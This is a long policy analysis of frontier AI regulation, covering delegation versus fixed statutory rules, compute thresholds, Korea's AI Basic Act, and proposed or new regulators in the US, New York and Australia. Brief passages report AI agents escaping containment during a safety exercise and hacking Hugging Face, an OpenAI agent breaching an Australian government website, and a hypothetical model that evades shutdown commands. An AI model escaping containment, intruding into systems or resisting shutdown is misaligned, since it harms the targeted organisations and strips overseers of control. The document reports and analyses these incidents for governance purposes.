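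Both committees wanted skeleton bills only in exceptional circumstances, with a full justification and tougher scrutiny of the resulting regulations. According to a speaker in Hansard's *Democracy Denied (DPRRC Report) Debate* (2023), the government replied that such bills could not be readily defined. The Hansard Society thinks these bills should be rare but may occasionally be necessary in some fields, including AI. The questions it suggests asking include whether a bill contains initial rules and a power to update them, and whether ministers have published draft regulations alongside it.

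The constitutional objection to delegation overlaps only partly with the safety objection. Peers who want more control over regulations would want it whether a minister was tightening the rules or loosening them. More scrutiny could slow down both kinds of change, and it would do little when a minister fails to make regulations at all.

### What legislatures do instead

Supporters of delegation reply that critics compare real ministries with an ideal parliament. Statutes also drift, as Callander and Krehbiel showed, and legislatures repeal, delay or fail to update them. The Online Safety Act runs to about 300 pages and took years of negotiation. Yan reports that less than three years after the act passed, Ofcom admitted that it lacked the power to deal with sexualised deepfakes made by the chatbot Grok, because of how the act applied to chatbots. In the American case, Congress had required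 no reports from frontier developers, so without a delegated power the government would not have had even the first survey answers.

Later governments can also undo the structures meant to protect an agency from them. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, which traced every Swedish executive agency between 1960 and 2014, argues that governments often reorganise agencies to remove constraints their predecessors built in.

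The fixed rule's loss was 2 on the assumption that each later parliament reset it to what the first parliament wanted. If later parliaments' aims also vary, with variance w around the first one's, the loss becomes 2 + w. With parties at −1 and 3, where delegation has a loss of 5, delegation is again the better choice once w exceeds 3. In Britain a government usually controls the House of Commons, so a new government can change most statutes and w may be nearly as large as v. In the United States a new majority often cannot get a repeal through the Senate, which keeps w small. But the same obstacle makes statutes hard to update, so an American compute threshold would probably stay out of date for longer.

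A legislature can also allow officials to change a rule in only one direction. According to the government's memorandum, the British policing bill contained a power for ministers to add offences to the list that can lead to registration for child cruelty, but not to remove existing ones. An AI statute could similarly set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and allow officials only to lower it. A later government could then leave the threshold unchanged but would need a vote to raise it. The drawback is that if training budgets grew until ordinary firms passed 10^26, only parliament could exempt them.

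## The case for fixed and predictable rules

A developer planning a large training run has to commit money to chips, electricity and staff months before the model exists. Before spending it, the developer wants to know whether a law will apply and what that law will require. Supporters of fixed and predictable rules argue that open-ended powers leave developers unsure of both. Some firms may then invest elsewhere, and others may take on duties that turn out not to apply to them, known as defensive compliance.

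Industry groups and their lawyers are the most frequent advocates of fixed and predictable rules. ITIF complains that terms such as "autonomy" and "adaptability" in the Korean act's definition of an AI system have no clear technical meaning, and that the definition could cover statistical models in spreadsheets. Two weeks before the act took effect, people in the Korean industry were still complaining that it was not specific or predictable enough, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the World's First AI Framework Act*.

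Some people who want stronger safeguards also want clearer rules. According to Lee, Korea's human rights commission warned that the unclear decree would probably lead to gaps and loopholes. Outsiders can check whether a developer has met a clear duty. If the duty is vague, a ministry that would rather not act can usually interpret it so that the developer has complied.

### Rules and standards

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) is the classic economic analysis of the choice between the two. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, officials decide what the law requires before anyone acts. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a court or regulator decides afterwards. Rules usually cost more to write, because officials have to work out the details first. Standards usually cost more to apply, and more to follow because people have to predict what a court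 will decide. People are also more likely to obey a law if they can easily find out what it requires.

Rules are a good choice for conduct that happens often. In an invented example, a detailed rule costs $5 million to write and a loose standard costs $1 million. Each firm that checks whether the law covers its product pays $10,000 for legal advice under the rule and $50,000 under the standard. The rule saves $40,000 per check, so after 100 checks the savings cover the extra $4 million it cost to write.

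Many firms sell software for hiring or lending, so officials would soon use a rule for them in more than 100 checks. Frontier training runs are much rarer. If developers worldwide start 20 a year and the rule goes out of date after two years, officials would use it for only 40 checks. Those checks would cost a total of $5.4 million with the rule and $3 million with the standard. The small number of developers and the fast pace of technological change both count against detailed rules for frontier AI.

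Korea has done nearly the reverse. The handful of frontier developers face a numerical threshold and two further conditions that require judgement, while a much larger group of ordinary firms face an open-ended test of whether their AI is "high-impact".

However, drafting and legal fees are small compared with the harm a dangerous model could do, and this weakens the case for standards for frontier AI. A standard that a court interprets after the harm has occurred is little use if the harm is irreversible. A regulator would have to apply the standard earlier, while the developer is still training or testing the model.

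In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommended starting mostly with high-level principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and moving towards specific rules as knowledge improves. They think regulators know too little to write good detailed rules now but can judge whether a company's practices are adequate. They also assume that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, which is plausible for companies with large legal departments but much less so for a start-up. If these assumptions are wrong, they say, a more rules-heavy approach might be better.

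Close supervision also needs a regulator with the staff and the will to do it. Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend urgently building up regulators' capacity alongside their principles. A country that adopted the principles without the supervision would lack the certainty of fixed rules and would gain little safety.

Vagueness and delegation are separate problems. The threshold of 10^26 FLOP is a delegated rule, but it is as clear to a developer in a decree as it would be in a statute. Delegation makes it harder to predict whether the number will be the same in two years. The National Assembly itself wrote the phrase "significant impact" into the definition of high-impact AI, so much of the uncertainty about that phrase comes from parliament.

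### A planned run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the law applies only from 10^26, the developer knows before it starts that the plan falls below the threshold. It also knows it has a margin of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of the planned run. Further training could use up that margin, so the developer still needs to know how officials count computation. The government could also amend the decree during a long training run.

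A law can add a judgement about risk to a numerical threshold either as a further condition or as an alternative. Korea's conditions are cumulative, so a system has to reach 10^26 and also be both state of the art and potentially dangerous. The developer at 8 × 10^25 is exempt, as it would be under the number alone. Only developers that reach 10^26 have to make the harder judgements, and they can avoid the legal risk by assuming that they are covered. If the law instead applied to any model that reached 10^26 or posed a comparable risk, the developer at 8 × 10^25 could not know before training whether it was covered, because nobody can test a model that does not yet exist.

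Under case-by-case designation, a minister decides which models to regulate. On 3 August 2026, ten Korean lawmakers led by Kim Sung-won proposed a version of this in a bill that would let the state designate AI models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*). A developer might know very little about whether its model would be regulated until the state designated it.

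| Legal test | What the developer knows before training | What could change its position |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | It has no frontier duties | More training, a new counting method or a lower threshold |
| 10^26 FLOP and serious risk | It has no frontier duties | The same three things |
| 10^26 FLOP or serious risk | It may have duties | Results of tests on the finished model |
| Designation by a minister | It has no duties yet | A minister's decision, perhaps after release |

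The tests that give this developer the most certainty are also most likely to miss a dangerous model. At the sixfold annual improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP a year from now would match one trained with 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP today. A fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover only today's model, while a competent minister with a power of designation could cover both.

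Designation also encourages defensive compliance. If early safety work costs a developer $1 million, and an unexpected designation would delay its release at a cost of $20 million, it should do the work whenever it thinks the chance of designation is above 5%. That money is wasted on a hiring tool that never needed the work, though a safety advocate might welcome the extra work on a model just under the frontier threshold.

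Some changes that industry bodies request would make the law harder to predict. ITIF wants the National Assembly to remove the compute threshold and have Korea's AI Safety Institute evaluate systems after deployment. Such evaluations might measure danger better, but a developer could not know the results when deciding whether to train a model.

### What has confused Korean firms

Nearly all the Korean evidence on uncertainty concerns high-impact AI, so it is a better guide to ordinary firms than to frontier developers. Firms disagree first about who has duties under the act, which covers businesses that develop and provide AI, or that use AI to provide products and services. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, gave the example of a bank that screens loan applicants with AI it built itself. The bank could argue that it is neither kind of business, because it provides customers with loans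 and keeps the AI in-house.

Kang wanted the law to rule out that reading, according to ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026). Loan applicants have the most to lose from the vague wording, because the bank might not tell them that AI had assessed them, and they would then have less chance to contest the result.

A firm's category can also change. Eichen, writing for the privacy association IAPP, explains that a company that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system becomes a developer under the government's guidance, even if it did not train the model. A company that fine-tunes a frontier model in a way that changes the model's risks may also take on the frontier duties.

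To decide whether a system is high-impact, a firm first checks whether it operates in a listed field, such as health care, energy or hiring, and then judges whether it could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. According to a lawyer's column, 정 (2026), *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, a program that ranks job applicants probably counts, but one that corrects spelling in their applications probably does not. A system with a human decision-maker falls outside the category only if that person really reviews the AI's output. The column treats promotion decisions and insurance underwriting as likely candidates because the statute lists hiring and loans only as examples. Kang regards insurance pricing and personnel decisions other than hiring as open questions.

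MSIT's support desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September 2026, according to ETNews's *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026). Of these, 212 concerned transparency duties and 117, about a quarter, concerned whether a system was high-impact, which firms have to settle before they can work out many of their other duties. Any new law produces questions, so the totals do not show that this one is unusually confusing.

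The most widely quoted evidence is a survey of 101 AI start-ups that Startup Alliance, a Korean start-up support body, published in December 2025. Asia Business Daily's *98% of AI Startups "Unprepared for AI Basic Act"* reports that 2% said they had a response plan and were preparing, 48.5% said they did not know the act's details and were not prepared, and another 48.5% said they knew about it but had not done enough. Asked what made particular provisions burdensome, the start-ups most often answered "unclear standards".

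These results are weaker evidence against vague law than the headline figure of 98% suggests. Nearly half the firms did not know what the act contained, and clearer drafting would not have helped a firm that had not read it. The survey also came out before the government finished the decree and the guidelines. It covered preparation, so it cannot show whether uncertainty reduced investment.

Evidence of defensive compliance is mostly anecdotal. In Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?*, Jung Jooyeon of Startup Alliance said start-ups increasingly tend to treat their technology as high-impact from the development stage, just in case. The same article describes one start-up employee with 420 pages of rules and guidelines to read. Some of the caution may be useful. Kang reports that companies are considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that fall outside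 the high-impact definition but could still harm consumers.

The act's fines are also probably too low to explain much caution at a large company. The government has promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year, though it can still order corrections.

### Asking the ministry for an answer

Supporters of delegation reply that officials can change rules and still tell firms how the law applies to them. One way is an advance ruling, which the regulator gives after a firm describes its plans. Article 33 of the Korean act provides something close to this. A firm must first assess whether its system is high-impact. If it is still unsure, it can ask MSIT for confirmation by sending a description of the product and an outline of the training data.

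MSIT takes a considerable time to reply and can extend the deadline, so the lawyer's column advises firms to allow for the wait in their launch schedules. The support desk offers free advice but does not decide a system's status. Eichen notes that even MSIT's formal confirmation is only administrative guidance and does not bind a court. Some start-ups also hesitate to give the government internal documents.

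Staffing is another weakness. 최 (2026) reports in *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직* that NIA, a public agency, supports the high-impact rules with eight employees, all of whom also have other duties. The agency's plan puts this work at about 30%. If that is the share of each person's time, the eight equal two to three full-time staff.

Advance rulings should work better for frontier developers, because there are few enough of them for a small expert team to answer. The developer planning 8 × 10^25 FLOP could ask before training whether computation spent generating training data counts towards the total, and get a useful answer. It could not get a reliable ruling at that stage on whether the finished model would be dangerous, and later fine-tuning could make even a ruling on the finished model out of date.

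### Criteria, safe harbours and notice periods

Published criteria would make ministerial designation easier to predict. For example, a law could let the minister designate a model only if it passed a named test of its ability to help build biological weapons. Developers would then know what to measure, though they would have to wait for the result. But publishing more text does not always help. Firms are still asking about "significant impact", a published criterion, after hundreds of pages of explanation.

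Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told ETNews that the government should clarify this criterion in the act or a binding decree rather than in a ministerial notice. Sun's proposal is compatible with delegation, since a decree is also a delegated rule. According to Seoul Shinmun's *AI 늦출 여유 없다* (2026), MSIT has instead begun to revise its guideline, aiming for January 2027 and promising the new version by the middle of that year. The minimum period without fines also ends in January 2027, so unless MSIT extends it, firms could face fines before they see the revised criteria.

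Moving the criteria into the statute would not guarantee stability either. 안 reports that lawmakers introduced nine bills to amend the act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. Most may never pass, but a firm planning several years ahead has to watch parliament as well as the ministry.

A safe harbour protects a firm from liability if it takes specified steps. Korea's decree has one for high-impact AI. A business that uses a system without materially changing it can adopt the developer's existing measures for risk management, explanation or user protection and count as compliant. It must still arrange its own human oversight and keep its own records. Eichen points out that the guidance doesn't explain what "adopt" means, so it is unclear in some cases whether a business is protected.

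A frontier safe harbour might protect developers who ran a specified set of safety tests. But tests go out of date, and a developer could pass all of them while knowing of a danger the tests did not cover. The law could withdraw protection from developers who ignored known dangers, though a court would then have to decide what the developer knew and how serious the danger was. An expiry date would be clearer, because developers would know how long the protection lasted, and it would also force officials to review the tests.

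Notice periods address the fear of sudden change. If the government lowered a threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP with six months' notice, a developer whose training run would use 8 × 10^25 FLOP could prepare its safety measures or shrink the run. It could also rush to finish before the new threshold applied, so the amendment would need to state whether it covered existing models.

At the current sixfold annual rate, the computation needed for a given capability would fall about 2.4-fold during the six-month notice period. Officials who wanted to cover what 10^26 FLOP can achieve today would therefore have to announce a threshold of about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. They could allow for gradual progress in this way, but not for a danger they discovered only after a model's release. They would then need an emergency power to act without notice, and developers would want the statute to define narrowly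 when officials could use it.

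## The case for a dedicated frontier AI regulator

Officials can use an emergency power well only if they understand frontier models and are willing to stand up to the companies that build them. Supporters of a dedicated regulator doubt that an ordinary ministry meets either condition. They agree with critics of delegation that delegated rules turn out weak, but they think the cause is that the officials who write them also have to promote the industry, as Korea's MSIT does, or know far less than the developers. They would give the same powers to an expert body with no responsibility for industrial policy.

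The United States created a dedicated regulator for nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors until Congress voted in 1974 to abolish it and give safety regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### Supervision and licensing

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) gives an early and detailed account of what a frontier AI regulator might do. Its many contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They expected self-regulation to be insufficient and compared two ways for a government to enforce safety standards.

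A supervisory authority acts after a developer breaks a rule. It can demand information, inspect sites, order audits, publish the names of offenders and fine them. In the worst cases it can shut a company out of the market. Acting afterwards works if a fine can deter the conduct or if someone can undo the harm, but it works badly if a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, because nobody can recall the copies.

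A licensing authority could require developers to get a licence before releasing a model, much as drug regulators require tests before a medicine goes on sale. Anderljung and colleagues thought developing a model might need a licence as well, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use models internally. They compared this to the special certificates that experimental aircraft need in the United States. But they would reserve licensing for the most dangerous activities, and thought it could be excessive for the AI systems of 2023.

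They did not recommend any particular agency, new or existing, for these powers. The proposals that followed have given four different answers.

### Two bills in the US Congress

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Anyone who refused could not release the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

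Under the bill, the Department of Energy would test AI systems and report the risks to their developers, but it sets no standard that a system must meet before release. A developer could release a system whatever the results. The department could not change the compute threshold alone. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. The department's main job would be to inform Congress. Within 360 days it would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing or a new agency, and update that advice every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

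Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025), a page on a bill-tracking site, lists the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate commerce committee on the day it was introduced. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much stronger proposal on 3 September 2026. They cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a new cabinet-level agency to enforce it. Advised by a board of experts, the agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal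 of dangerous capabilities.

Under the Sanders-Casar plan, all advanced AI development would stop until the agency was running and had established rules and a process for reviewing models. Inaction by officials would therefore hurt developers, whereas chatbot companies in Britain carry on as before when a minister leaves a power over chatbots unused. The industry would lobby for rules, though probably for weak ones, and a president who wanted to end the pause could appoint somebody to write them quickly.

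The bill has not become law. Its sponsors' summary does not explain how they would fund the agency or whether the president could dismiss its head at will. Presidents can normally dismiss cabinet members at will, so a cabinet-level agency would have high status but probably little independence.

### New York's office

New York has gone furthest in practice towards a dedicated frontier AI regulator. Its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives oversight of frontier AI to the Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) office. DIGIT is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers.

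The act's heavier duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, send DIGIT regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) lets DIGIT make rules to implement the act and consider further reporting or publication requirements. The compute threshold is in the statute, so only the legislature can change it. From 2028, DIGIT must report every year and recommend any changes to the act it thinks necessary.

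A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of DIGIT's costs. This resembles a licence, but DIGIT does not have to be satisfied that the model is safe. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts. DIGIT can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. For more serious violations, the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations.

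DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Australia's plan

In July 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an Office of AI in his own department to draft national standards, with a bill due in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. Greens senator David Shoebridge objected to the office's lack of statutory powers, the broadcaster SBS reported. He wanted an independent regulator instead, according to the Augusta-Margaret River Times' *Australia's new AI plan puts big tech companies ahead of Aussies*. Opposition leader Angus Taylor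 thought even the office was too much bureaucracy.

The government changed course after a security breach. On 18 June an OpenAI agent entered a government website that publishes health statistics, and OpenAI did not inform the government until September. On 10 November Albanese announced a safety regulator to enforce legislated standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Companies would have to manage serious risks, secure their models throughout development and report incidents quickly, including cases where a model acts against its developer's intentions. They would also need third-party evaluations of their models, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* for IAPP.

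The government has not set the penalties, and ZDNet Korea reported on 14 November that the detailed criteria and timetable would come later. The legislation will also have to specify whether the regulator can block a release, who funds the regulator and who can dismiss its head.

| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Sanders-Casar bill | New York's RAISE Act | Australia's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Programme in the Department of Energy | New cabinet-level agency | Office in the Department of Financial Services | New AI safety regulator |
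| Rulemaking | Can propose a new definition of covered systems, which Congress must approve | Sets safety rules and a model review process | Can make rules to implement the act, possibly with new reporting duties | Enforces standards in legislation; other powers undecided |
| Power to stop a model | Only if the developer refuses to take part | Development stops until rules exist; the agency then enforces the ban and supervises removal of dangerous capabilities | Only through the filing and payment requirement | Undecided |
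| Funding | No dedicated source | Not specified | Levy on large developers | Undecided |
| Who can dismiss the head | The president can dismiss the Secretary of Energy | Probably the president | The superintendent of financial services, within civil service law | Undecided |
| Status, early December 2026 | No recorded action since referral to committee | Not law | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Bill due in early 2027 |

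Suppose a large developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and finds in its own tests that the model sometimes evades shutdown commands. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Department of Energy would test the model and report the danger, but could not prevent its release. New York's act would require the developer to publish a summary of its risk assessment. The attorney general could sue if the developer released the model in violation of its own safety framework, but the act would not stop a release that the framework allowed. Only the Sanders-Casar agency would clearly be responsible for getting the dangerous capability removed. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP could have the same fault and fall outside both the New York act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

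### What independence requires

A regulator can be formally separate and still do what a minister wants. Lawmakers who want it to be independent usually protect its leadership, funding and staff.

If a minister can dismiss the head of a regulator at any time, the head has to consider before each unpopular decision whether the minister will tolerate it. A fixed term of perhaps six years, with dismissal only for misconduct or incapacity, removes that worry. A board whose members' terms end in different years gives more protection, because a new government cannot replace them all at once. In the United States, the courts may not allow Congress to limit the president's power to dismiss agency heads in this way.

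A government can also weaken a regulator by cutting its budget, which attracts less attention than abolishing it. Funding the regulator through a levy on developers makes this harder, provided that developers cannot choose how much to pay. The regulator also needs its own staff, because it cannot set its own priorities if it borrows people from a ministry or shares them with other programmes. In Korea, all eight employees assigned to the high-impact AI rules also had other duties.

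New York's office has only some of this protection. The law makes large developers cover the office's costs, but the superintendent who oversees it holds office "at the pleasure of the governor", according to the New York State Senate's *Section 202 Superintendent* (2014). According to Public.Law's *N.Y. Financial Services Law Section 205* (2014), the heads of the department's units serve at the superintendent's pleasure, except where civil service law provides otherwise. A governor who wanted lighter regulation could therefore change the office's leadership by replacing the superintendent. The governor could not dismiss the attorney general, who brings the larger cases and whom New Yorkers elect separately. The EU's AI Office is also part of a larger institution, the European Commission.

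### Stability and capture

The earlier model of elections shows how fixed terms might help. When two parties with biases of −1 and 3 took turns controlling a delegated rule, the parliament that passed the law had an average loss of 5, compared with 2 under a fixed rule. Suppose a board with staggered terms always has equal numbers of each party's appointees, and they settle halfway between their parties' positions. The board's bias is then 1 under every government, and the loss falls to 1. If the members cannot agree and revise the rule only every four years, the loss rises to 3, so a balanced board is useful only if it can reach decisions.

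Another assumption in the model was that officials know how dangerous an AI system is. An unbiased independent board whose estimates of danger had an error variance of 3 would produce a loss of 3, which is worse than the fixed rule. Taking the decision away from politicians does not help much if the people who replace them cannot judge AI systems.

Stephenson's argument about American presidents supports the same conclusion as the first calculation, since some insulation from elected politicians reduces policy swings. The best-known empirical evidence comes from central banks. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared developed countries and found lower inflation where central banks were more independent, with no clear effect on growth. Countries whose voters dislike inflation may also be more willing to create independent central banks, so independence may not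 explain the whole difference. A central bank also has a target that the public can check every month. A frontier AI regulator would have no equivalent, and years without a disaster could be due to good regulation or to luck.

The history of Sweden's agencies suggests that legal protection lasts only as long as the law that contains it. The Hawley-Blumenthal programme would be even easier to end, because opponents would only have to block its renewal after seven years.

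A regulator that is independent of politicians can still become too close to industry. In 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein argued that American regulatory commissions tend to start out vigorous and grow closer to the firms they regulate as public interest fades. Without political allies, a commission may come to rely on the industry for support. This is a serious problem for the case for a dedicated regulator, because the independence that protects it from a minister who favours developers also protects it from one who wants to be stricter.

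### Scarce experts and a single industry

Developers compete for the experts a regulator would need, and can pay them far more. Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator without enough expertise must rely on what companies tell it, which makes capture more likely. Supporters reply that a shortage of experts is a reason to bring them together in one regulator instead of spreading them across ministries. Because there are few frontier developers, several dozen good people might be enough, and a levy could fund higher salaries if civil service rules allowed them.

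Governments can also build expertise outside the regulator. New York is setting up a research centre to examine whether AI systems are secure and whether people can manipulate them, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). The centre is at Binghamton University and has $55 million in funding, Chip Dispatch reports. Its researchers could give the state technical advice that does not come from developers.

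A regulator that oversees only one industry may be especially easy to capture. Its staff talk mainly to that industry and may look there for their next job, and the frontier AI industry is only a handful of companies. A ministry responsible for many industries depends less on any one of them. This is a reason to prefer a general regulator to a single-industry one, but not a reason to prefer a ministry that must also promote the AI industry's growth.

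New York's arrangement is a possible compromise. DIGIT can specialise in technology, while its parent department also oversees banks and insurers, so AI companies are only some of the firms it deals with. But a superintendent handling a banking crisis may have little time for AI.

Anderljung and colleagues list other precautions, such as consulting a wide range of groups, using independent experts, rotating staff between roles and making officials wait before they take jobs at companies they regulated. The waiting period makes recruitment harder. An engineer who would work at the regulator for a year and then have to spend a year out of the industry may never apply. A government that wants expert staff who are independent of developers will probably have to pay for them, for example with long contracts or a salary during the waiting period.

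### Overreach

People blame a safety regulator when something it approved causes harm, but few notice the benefits they lose when it delays a useful product. A regulator with no responsibility for growth may therefore become too strict. Anderljung and colleagues worry that excessive rules could slow safety research, and that regulation can strengthen large companies against new competitors.

The Sanders-Casar plan is the most open to this objection. Its summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Officials might apply that definition to models already on sale, depending on how they measured human ability, and people who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

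Supporters can answer that legislators should limit what the regulator covers and define its strongest powers narrowly. New York's revenue test, for example, spares small companies the heaviest duties. They may also accept some strictness. On the earlier assumption that lax errors are four times as bad as strict ones, a regulator that is slightly too strict is a quarter as bad for parliament as a ministry that is equally too lax. Someone who thinks delay does as much damage as danger will see no advantage in choosing the stricter regulator.

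### The time it takes to start

A new regulator needs premises, staff, procedures and a chief before it can make its first decision. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor proposed an AI oversight office, DIGIT, the following January, Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026) reports. The final version of the Act became law in March 2026. The office got its first full-time employee that September, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). That was 15 months after the legislature passed the Act, even though the office was built on an existing department. Ho and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, which is about tenfold over those 15 months.

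The Hawley-Blumenthal bill gives the Department of Energy 90 days to set up its programme, which looks ambitious compared with New York's experience. Another option is to let an existing ministry use the powers first and transfer them to the new regulator on a date set in the statute. Without a fixed date, the ministry might find reasons to keep the powers.

### Licensed private auditors

Some people would leave most testing to private firms. The government would license auditors and set the results they must achieve, and each developer would hire one to examine its models. Private auditors can pay market salaries and update their tests without waiting for a ministry. They could also compete to find cheaper or more accurate methods.

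Letting developers choose their auditors weakens the audits, because auditors want to be hired again and lenient ones will win business from strict ones. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. A public body could assign auditors to developers, collect the fees itself, repeat a sample of the tests and withdraw licences from firms that missed serious faults. Each of these remedies requires officials who understand the tests.

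Auditors also need access to the models they test. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that outside testers have enough expertise, time, money and access to test a model under realistic conditions, and that a regulator or the public see the results. They warn that a shallow audit can give false assurance. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer must describe how it uses third parties and how much outside evaluators took part, but it can decide how much outside testing to commission. Australia plans to make outside evaluations compulsory, and will have to decide who chooses the evaluator.

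## Korea: how the government has used its power over frontier AI rules

South Korea leaves its frontier AI rules to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which has had binding powers over frontier developers since 22 January 2026. Models have become much more capable since then. If supporters of delegation are right, the ministry should have tightened the rules in response. Critics would expect it to have loosened them or left them unchanged.

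### What parliament fixed in Article 32

Article 32 of the AI Basic Act applies to AI systems with "cumulative computational power exceeding thresholds set by Presidential Decree", according to the English summary published by Chambers. The National Assembly chose computing power as the measure and set the duties, which run from assessing risks to sending the results to the minister. It left the government to set the threshold and to explain in a notice how companies are to comply, as BSA (2026) describes in its comments on the draft notice. Officials can make these duties more or less demanding, but only the National Assembly can add a different kind of duty, such as obtaining a licence before release.

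BSA and ZDNet Korea both report that a system must meet two conditions besides the decree's computation threshold. It must use the most advanced AI technology, and it must pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. The threshold is the best-known part of the decree, and the law firm Cooley (2026) describes the covered systems by that alone.

Computation is the only criterion in Article 32 itself. The government used its delegated power to add conditions about technology and risk, which narrowed the law before it took effect. Somebody who wanted stricter rules might argue in court that a power to set a computation standard does not include a power to exempt systems that reach it. MSIT could reply that the extra conditions avoid imposing an expensive duty on systems that parliament was never worried about.

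The table applies the test to four invented cases. In each, the government believes the system could help an attacker shut down power grids.

| System | Covered now? | What it would take to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, latest methods | Yes | Nothing |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, outdated methods | No | A decree without the technology condition |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP, latest methods | No | A decree with a lower number |
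| Any amount of computation, but it fails a safety test | Only if it meets all three conditions | An amendment to the act |

The risk condition already lets the government use a capability test to exempt models, but under the act it cannot use such a test to extend the rules to models below the computation threshold.

The government could partly get around this by lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP and relying on the technology and risk conditions to exclude ordinary models. In practice, this would be close to a capability test, and it would require only a change to the decree. But many more developers would have to judge whether their systems posed a serious risk, and a court might object that the computation standard the National Assembly asked for now had little effect. Amending the Act would be safer, but the Assembly's consent is less essential than the wording of Article 32 suggests.

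### Which models qualify

In September 2025 MSIT said that no Korean or foreign model met the 10^26 standard, though it expected some to do so soon, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. This is hard to reconcile with the estimates Park cites, which put GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, both already released, well above the threshold. Officials may have been considering the other conditions too, or may have counted only figures that developers had confirmed.

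MSIT has not publicly identified a qualifying model since, or said whether Article 32 covers GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that set off a debate in Korea in September 2026 about slowing AI down. Developers are supposed to determine for themselves whether a system is covered. The ministry's 2025 draft guidelines gave them several ways to count computation, including theoretical estimates and hardware logs, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. Outsiders can attempt a theoretical estimate, but only the developer has the logs, so the ministry would have to ask for them if it doubted a company's figure.

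The threshold of 10^26 FLOP came from an American national security memorandum, according to The Asia Business Daily. ZDNet Korea still reported the same figure in mid-November 2026. At the sixfold annual improvement that Ho and colleagues estimate, the government would have had to lower the threshold to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by early December to cover the same level of capability as on 22 January. MSIT did not loosen the rule, but leaving the threshold unchanged probably had a similar effect.

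### The safety notice

The best evidence of tightening is in the draft notice on how developers should carry out their safety duties. An early version, which MSIT published in September 2025, would have given companies seven days to report a serious incident, according to Baker Botts. They would also have had to submit their safety results within three months of confirming that a system was covered, update them within a month of a major change or new risk, and report annually after that.

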